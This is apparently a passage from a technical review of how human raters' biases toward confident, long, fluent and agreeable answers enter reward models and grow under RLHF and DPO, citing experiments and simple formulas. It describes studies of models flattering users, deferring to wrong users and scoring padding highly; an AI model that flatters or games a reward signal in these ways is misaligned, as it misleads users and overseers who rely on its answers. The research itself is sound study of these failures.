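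If hedged answers tend to be worse, a rater who can't check the facts has good reason to avoid them. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their confidence while answering multiple-choice questions. The models were right in 53% of the answers that expressed certainty and 32% of those that expressed doubt. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind, and each is right at these rates independently of the other. Then there is a 36% chance that only the confident answer is right (0.53 × 0.68) and a 15% chance that only the hedged one is (0.47 × 0.32). So when exactly one is right, it is the confident one 71% of the time.

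The same may be true of other surface features, since Lamparth and colleagues note that these are partly informative about quality. A long, tidy answer, for example, suggests that its writer took some care. Raters who rely on such signs may be doing the best they can when they have to judge what they can't check. If so, the problem is more with the task than with the raters.

Such signs stop being useful when they no longer correlate with accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the assertive instruction made answers sound more confident without reducing errors. Training on raters' votes could have the same effect.

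People are also slow to recover after confident answers have misled them. Zhou and colleagues had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of the trivia game, this time with full answers and feedback after every round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers they were shown were wrong.

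In one group, confident answers were always right and hesitant ones always wrong, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds sounded confident. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and 86% afterwards, even though tone matched correctness in every later round. When five right answers sounded unsure instead, the lasting effect was smaller, with averages of 66% and then 98%. Ordinary players would probably score lower than these averages, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Raters who compare answers for training usually get no feedback, so they may never discover that a model's confidence is misleading.

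### Length and grammar against facts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how raters choose between a correct answer that is short or clumsy and a fluent one that is wrong. They chose 40 general questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. They read every answer and edited those that didn't match the intended version. Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

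The raters were 377 people from Mechanical Turk and 20 experts, who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They picked the better of two answers or called a tie, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings. These start at 1,000, and a higher rating means more wins:

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
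| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct with bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones. With that gap, the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Among experts, it would win only 31%. Crowd workers also treated major factual errors as about as serious as bad grammar, while experts considered the factual errors far more serious.

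Raters may reasonably prefer the long correct answer to the short one, but it is harder to defend preferring a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one. A rater who can't check facts may have to go by appearances, but anyone could doubt the ten cups of coffee without looking anything up.

Careless reading explains some of this. Crowd workers often declared ties, and all their ratings lay between 921 and 1,091. Random choices pull every rating towards 1,000, but they don't favour the wrong answer. Each kind of answer appeared in about 880 of the crowd's judgements, so a gap of 55 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The crowd seems to have read too quickly to notice the errors and then judged by length. The experts' ratings are much less certain because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their judgements.

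### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user predicted raters' choices. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agreement directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

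Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that GPT-4o wrote the approving replies and then rewrote them to disapprove. The rewritten replies kept the original style but took their arguments from a human commenter, so they differed from the originals in both reasons and verdict. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

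The table gives the estimated effect of approval instead of disapproval. Trust runs from 0 to 7 and the other scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
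| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated approving replies as better and trusted them more, although the replies made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Approval raised the quality ratings by about half a point to a point, which could easily decide which of two otherwise similar answers a rater prefers.

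A warm, human tone did not change how much the replies swayed people's judgement of the conflict. People rated a reply about 0.6 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than the same reply with an AI label.

Participants judged replies about their own behaviour, real or imagined, so the results apply more to chatbot users who vote on their own conversations than to hired raters who read someone else's. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater compares two replies.

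Another limit is that the replies took either the person's side or the other side. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore mean that people like agreement, dislike criticism, or both.

Later experiments suggest that dislike of criticism is a large part of it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on preparing for online discussions, people rated their trust in a balanced chatbot at 5.49 on average, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, but they didn't trust the reinforcing one more than the balanced one.

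Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with a default version that had no such instruction. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In a second study, 198 people each used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

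The default was already fairly agreeable. On one set of questions it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. People therefore preferred a less reliable model to the objective one, but additional sycophancy brought no measurable gain. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small gain.

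People do seem to be drawn to agreement when they want advice about their own lives. In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. If raters vote for the chatbot they would like to keep talking to, their votes may reflect how understood they felt more than how good the advice was.

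### Order, time and expertise

The order of the answers is the easiest influence to remove. Wu and Aji found that crowd workers leaned towards the first answer and experts towards the second, but they showed every pair in both orders, which gave each answer the same advantage. Ibrahim and colleagues, though, found that the order in which people tried the three chatbots made no difference to their choice.

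Giving raters more time probably helps, but these experiments don't measure how much, because none randomly assigned raters to work quickly or slowly. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Two 100-word answers take most people about 50 seconds to read, so the delay didn't guarantee that workers had read both.

The raters who looked for errors for Hosking and colleagues also worked quickly. They earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read two answers, check each for seven kinds of error and look up any doubtful facts. Raters paid by the pair earn less per hour when they check carefully, so telling them to use Google may achieve little.

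The experts in Wu and Aji's study caught many more factual errors than the crowd did, but they took about two minutes per pair, and their degrees didn't make them specialists in the topics. Their advantage may have come from patience as much as from knowledge. They still favoured length, rating the long correct answer 133 points above the short one, compared with a gap of 121 points for the crowd.

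Knowledge matters more when a mistake is hard to see. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a technical problem with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most couldn't tell the two apart when interviewers asked. The problem was hard and took up much of their attention, which left less for judging the help they got.

### What raters are asked

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that collecting preferences without clear guidance produces systematic errors as well as noise. A possible remedy is to give raters a list of things to check. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when raters had looked for those errors than when they had no list. The list may have made raters take errors more seriously, but the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so some of the closer match may only show that they were being consistent.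 A list also can't make raters penalise an error they don't notice.

Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Crowd workers still rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955) almost the same for accuracy, while experts clearly distinguished between them.

Asking raters directly about a property of an answer works better when they can see that property in the text. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people whether a chatbot agreed uncritically, flattered them or was overexcited. They rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on these traits than less sycophantic ones. Raters may therefore be able to report flattery accurately even if they reward it when asked only which answer is better. A developer could collect both judgements and decide how much the flattery should count. This wouldn't solve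 the harder case where the user is wrong about a fact and the rater doesn't know it.

Warning people about flattery is less promising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it swayed them. A warning to raters might likewise lower the scores they give to flattering answers without helping them judge whether the advice is right.

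## Tests of reward models: how they copy and distort raters' biases

A reward model can look more biased than its raters even when it has learned their choices perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a friendly version of the egg answer to a plain one with the same facts, and the same is true for any other question. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the friendly version 0.41 points higher on every question. Across 100 such pairs, raters choose the friendly version about 60 times, but the reward model scores it higher all 100 times.

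A higher count for the model than for the raters therefore doesn't prove that the model distorted what they wanted. Counts on opposite sides of 50% are much stronger evidence of distortion, because copying a preference shouldn't reverse it. The model's count matters even without distortion, since best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

### Rewriting twice

Suppose a researcher wants a counterfactual pair for length, and the original answer is "Seven minuts for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." A language model asked to make it longer will probably correct the spelling too. If the longer version scores higher, the corrected spelling may be the reason.

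Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel such side effects by rewriting twice. The rewriter lengthens the answer, then shortens the long version again. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the researchers compare them with each other and ignore the original. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for what length contributes to the score of the long and short versions, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ for the contribution of everything else the rewriter touched. The difference in score is

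$$(\ell_1 + e_1) - (\ell_0 + e_0) = (\ell_1 - \ell_0) + (e_1 - e_0).$$

The last bracket averages to zero if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. The formula also assumes that length and the side effects simply add up in the score.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then measured how much the opening vowel, which should have almost no effect, changed a reward model's score. In one example, GPT-4o changed the opening word and also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When it changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Using only the first rewrite would have attributed the two-point difference to the vowel. Across the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

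On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias came from how people measured it. But the method is least reliable for length, because lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to remove them, so the side effects of the two rewrites may not cancel.

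### Five properties judged by people and by models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to compare reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. They made 100 pairs for each of five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three paid participants judged each pair for four of the properties, and three of the researchers judged each vagueness pair, because those questions required expert knowledge. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same answers.

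The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of raters did so in only 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models lacked most of people's dislike of jargon. The length comparison had about 90 usable pairs, which gives the 60.1% a margin of error of roughly ten points. The models' preference for wordy answers may therefore be slight, but the gap between them and people is too wide to be due to chance.

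Across all five properties, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Models and people can favor a property at similar overall rates and still disagree on many individual pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the models slightly less often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

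Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters voting by coin toss would average 75% on this measure. The votes on length averaged 71.9% and those on sycophancy 74.1%, so even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with many of these majorities.

The researchers also measured the correlation between each added property and being chosen, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five properties, it was slightly negative for people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positive for the models' choices (+0.36).

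### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models had learned from the same public collection, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. People labelled only a small part of the collection, although the researchers describe these choices as human preferences.

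Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who or what labelled each part of the original 81,973 pairs:

| Source of the labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Even the 17% is too high, because nearly half of those pairs concern harmful or innocent requests, for which a fixed rule decided whether the refusal or the helpful reply counted as better. Only 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the collection, are based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were. The four reward models were trained on a later version with about 77,000 pairs, after its makers removed prompts that overlapped with a test, but the proportions are nearly the same.

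The reward models' preference for jargon may therefore be a fairly accurate copy of labels that mostly came from other models. The experiment shows that these reward models differ from people, but not how much of the difference arose while they were learning from raters.

### From a small preference to a near-rule

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a researcher can delete the bold type from an answer without touching a word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 such pairs for each of six patterns and tested several preference models. One of them, FsfairX, had learned from a public collection of 700,000 comparisons with a mixture of human and machine labels. The table sets the share of answers in that collection that contained each pattern beside FsfairX's own choices:

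| Pattern | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | FsfairX favoured the version with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| List | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

FsfairX had the same preferences as its training data on all six patterns, but they were usually much stronger. In the training data, the answer with bold text would have won about 58% of the pairs in which only one answer had it, assuming bold text occurred independently in the two answers. The model favoured the answer with bold text in 95.5%. A small, steady addition to the score for bold text would produce this result if nothing else separated the two answers.

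Zhang and colleagues also created a bias on purpose. They started with comparisons that GPT-4 had scored and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the rest favoured lists in 51% of test pairs and bold text in 57.5%. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labelled as better. About 100 list pairs were enough to raise the figure for lists to 71.5%, and it reached 77.5% when list pairs made up 0.7% of the training data (at most about 500 pairs). The same share of bold pairs raised the figure for bold text to 88%.

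So few pairs could do this partly because no other data contradicted them. The filtered data contained no case in which a plain answer beat a formatted one, and in the added pairs formatting was the only possible reason for the label. Ordinary data includes wins for both plain and formatted answers, so 500 careless votes would probably do less harm there. It comes closest to the experiment's conditions when a pattern is rare, as bold text was in FsfairX's training data.

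### Reward models that penalise length

Developers now try to remove reward models' preference for long answers. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its series of reward models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, resists style biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models: three from this series, a recent one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

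A language model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one of about the same length for each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result after a correction described below.

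| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of the same length, and when the lengths differed it gave the longer one a higher score. The four newer models could distinguish them, but the correct solution outscored the wrong one less often when it was padded, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. A reward model may reasonably deduct something for padding, but not so much that a wrong solution wins. The rewriting may also have introduced some mistakes, which would account for part of the drop.

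The *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, whose models penalise padding in mathematics, may still favour long, formatted answers in ordinary chat. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter had rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models agreed with the voter in only 32.8% of these pairs on average. A 1.7 billion parameter model from the Skywork series agreed in 22.9%.

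The 32.8% covers only votes that went against length and formatting, so it is not an overall error rate. Suppose 70% of people would choose the longer answer in some pair because it is better. The test would include that pair only if the vote came from one of the other 30%, and a reward model that agreed with the majority would be marked wrong. Comparison with a matching set of votes for the longer answer would show how much of the disagreement comes from bias.

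### Confident wording

Reward models also favour answers that sound sure. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used for PPO gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in newer reward models when they compared direct answers with ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using questions on general knowledge, reasoning, academic subjects and school mathematics.

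A good reward model might score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score both above any wrong answer. If both answers are wrong, it should score the hedged one higher. But hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was only 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones. In school mathematics, Skywork-Llama scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases.

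Raters' own dislike of doubt looked much weaker in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. Training could have turned a small preference in the votes into a nearly consistent one in the scores, as with bold text. But Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much the models amplify raters' preferences.

They also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. A reliable reward model would favour "high" on questions it could answer and "low" on questions it couldn't. The correlation between the label each model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

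### Agreement with a user who is wrong

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. If the suggestion is wrong, the model should still score the correct answer highest.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
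| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |

All five models often abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. Deference doesn't explain all of these changes. The DeBERTa model also abandoned 40% of its correct answers when the user suggested those same answers, so any change to the prompt may be enough to change its answers. AllenAI-Llama's results fit sycophancy better, since it almost always agreed with a user who was right and usually agreed with one who was wrong.

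These results are compatible with the finding that reward models and people chose agreeable answers at similar rates. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how warmly an answer agreed with an opinion, whereas these results come from cases where the user was wrong about a question with a correct answer.

### Why a surface property is easier to learn than correctness

A reward model can detect length or a list from the text alone, but judging a boiling time for eggs requires knowledge about eggs. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the training pairs. A model that uses only length fits these pairs best when it scores the longer answer 1.39 points higher, which corresponds to an 80% predicted chance that the longer answer wins. Each pair then changes this gap in proportion to one minus the predicted chance of the rater's choice. Pairs that the longer answer won widen the gap with a weight of 0.2,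 and the others narrow it with a weight of 0.8. In 100 pairs, these changes cancel because 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8, so the reward for length stops changing.

Training can still reduce the loss on the 20 exceptions. The model could learn what made those shorter answers better, or it could memorise the 20 pairs. Memorising them doesn't help with new pairs, so the model still judges those by length. This is more likely when raters miss errors, because if their choices depend only weakly on correctness, learning to recognise correctness does little to reduce the loss.

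Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found evidence of this process in PRISM and Community Alignment, where the users themselves chose between answers. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and missing from five. If the model gives the user's choice a probability of 90% after training on that comparison and 20% without it, the difference of 70 percentage points measures how much it memorised.

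In PRISM, which language model wrote an answer was among the strongest influences on the results. The reward model's inputs never included the names of the 21 models, so it must have responded to their styles. On new comparisons, it favoured the styles of models that users generally liked. When a user had rejected an answer from one of these models, the reward model often predicted that choice only if it had trained on that comparison.

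Length and refusals followed the same pattern. The reward model predicted users' choices well in new comparisons when the user had chosen the longer answer or the one that complied with the request, but it had to memorise many of the exceptions. The most heavily memorised comparisons in PRISM included some in which the chosen answer was a single word. A larger reward model produced similar results overall.

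Recognising which model wrote an answer is a useful shortcut for a reward model, because stronger models usually write better answers. The shortcut fails when a weak model writes a good answer or a strong model writes a poor one. It was unavailable in Community Alignment, where one model wrote every answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model for this dataset memorised the choices of users from a second recruitment round, which is also a feature of how the dataset was made. Their analysis shows associations and doesn't test what happens inside the reward model.

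Fein and colleagues looked for a similar preference in finished reward models by measuring how typical each answer was for each of ten language models. The correlation between typicality and the reward model's score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of the ten. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes contradictory judgements of reworded answers to features that predict preferences but stop doing so after small changes in wording.

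### Adding counterexamples and editing the model

If the training data links a surface property to quality, developers can add pairs in which the rejected answer has that property. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs in which neither answer had a given property and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each property. The models then favoured the altered version less often, by 15 percentage points for length, 26 for jargon and 30 for vagueness. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

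Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but only the improvements for jargon (17 points) and vagueness (23 points) were clearly larger than chance would produce. The 3.4-point improvement for length could easily be noise. Disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which could also be noise. Some increase for structure would make sense, though, because the new pairs always put structure in the worse answer, while people usually like it.

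Fein and colleagues instead edited reward models that had already been trained. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for padded solutions and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that represents padding. They removed that direction from the representation of every answer:

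$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

In the mathematics test, this recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to padding in three of the four newer models, but much less in the fourth, Skywork-Llama. It also removed the DeBERTa model's preference for long solutions. The average score on RewardBench 2, a harder general test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method almost eliminated the penalty for hedging but gave mixed results with confidence labels. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, the correlation between the favoured label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the edit also removed useful information about the model's knowledge. A gentler edit avoided that loss.

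The method didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

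## Optimisation experiments: how a small bias becomes a large one

When developers train a policy against a reward model that slightly favours long answers, long answers become more common, and the policy may end up writing answers longer than almost any that raters judged. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts how far a property such as length will shift. Experiments since 2022 show how accurate this prediction is and when further optimisation starts to make answers worse.

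### From a score to a shift

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let $g$ be any property of an answer that a researcher can write as a number, such as its word count, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Reweighting the answers changes the average of $g$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change:

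$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Both terms on the right describe answers from the starting model. The covariance measures how closely $g$ and the weight rise and fall together, so a property becomes more common exactly when answers with more of it tend to get larger weights. If scores differ by much less than β, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

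$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)}{\beta}.$$

Halving β or doubling every score therefore doubles the shift. The property can shift even if it isn't rewarded directly. If the starting model's longer answers happen to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy alone will make answers longer.

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a question are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30. Suppose also that every 30 extra words adds 0.1 to the score, and that nothing else in the score is related to length. A rater then picks an answer that is 30 words longer over an otherwise equal one 52.5% of the time. Even a thousand votes on such pairs would not reliably distinguish this from an even split.

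Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average length. At β = 0.05, length multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{0.1z/0.05} = e^{2z}$. The normal distribution is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$, and the product of the two is

$$e^{-z^2/2}\,e^{2z} = e^{2}\,e^{-(z-2)^2/2}.$$

This is the same bell curve shifted up by two standard deviations. The average answer grows from 100 words to 160, a length that only 2.3% of the original answers reached. At β = 0.5, the same bias would have added six words.

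### A small gap in the data and long answers from DPO

Developers can estimate the shift from a dataset before they train anything. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model and their scores are close, the Bradley–Terry model implies that chosen answers exceed rejected ones by about $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)$ on average. The expected shift is then

$$\frac{\bar{g}_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{g}_{\text{rejected}}}{\beta}.$$

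In the example, chosen answers would average 3 words more than rejected ones, and 3/0.05 gives the 60 extra words.

Real datasets have gaps of about this size. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen replies in Anthropic's dialogues averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. These answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers.

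At β = 0.05, the formula predicts 78 extra tokens for the dialogues, which would double their length, and 54 for the summaries, which would make them about two and a half times as long. The match is only rough, because DPO may not reach the best policy and the model that Park and colleagues trained didn't write all the answers in these datasets. Still, a gap of three or four tokens, which looks negligible in a table of averages, could be enough to explain the doubling.

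Biased labels may not be the only cause. Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO itself depends on length. This is plausible because DPO scores an answer by adding up one term per token, so longer answers have more terms. If DPO does add length by itself, some of the agreement with the formula is a coincidence.

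How much a model relies on length also depends on its size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well length alone predicted the scores implied by DPO models. Length predicted them much better for a 1 billion parameter model than for models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and better when training had moved the policy less. The paper suggests that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, uses the simplest features first. A larger β may therefore limit the growth in length while making length account for more of the remaining change.

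### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer replies in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains raters' choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

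| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
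| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Of the datasets compared, WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers, but its reward model's scores were the most closely tied to length, and PPO lengthened answers the most when trained against it. That reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of new human choices, barely better than always picking the longer answer. It seems to have learned little besides length that PPO could use.

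To measure how much of the reward gain was not due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. For WebGPT, rewards hardly rose within the groups, so nearly all the gain came from answers getting longer. The figure for Stack may understate the role of length, because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

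One weakness of this method is that few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The total gain in reward fell from 0.82 to 0.20, and the share not due to length rose to 15%. For RLCD, the stronger penalty lowered that share from 27% to 19%. Weaker optimisation reduced the gain, but length still accounted for most of it in both datasets.

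For the last row of the table, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything about an answer except its length:

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target between 120 and 250 tokens. This reward improved the win rate about as much as the learned one did. OpenAI models imitating human judges decided the winners, and such judges may favour length themselves, but that doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers simply took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained for length alone won 56% with an average of 118 tokens.

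The KL penalty may explain why training for length improved the answers. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. If so, a reward for length can improve content by accident, at least when the starting model's answers are too short.

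In one WebGPT example, the question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO with the learned reward, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it also added more than a hundred words about magnets, the nails and the other options.

Length doesn't grow when the reward model doesn't score longer answers higher. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO didn't make the answers longer. The covariance formula would predict somewhat shorter answers, which is correct about the lack of growth but not about the size of the change.

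### When more optimisation makes answers worse

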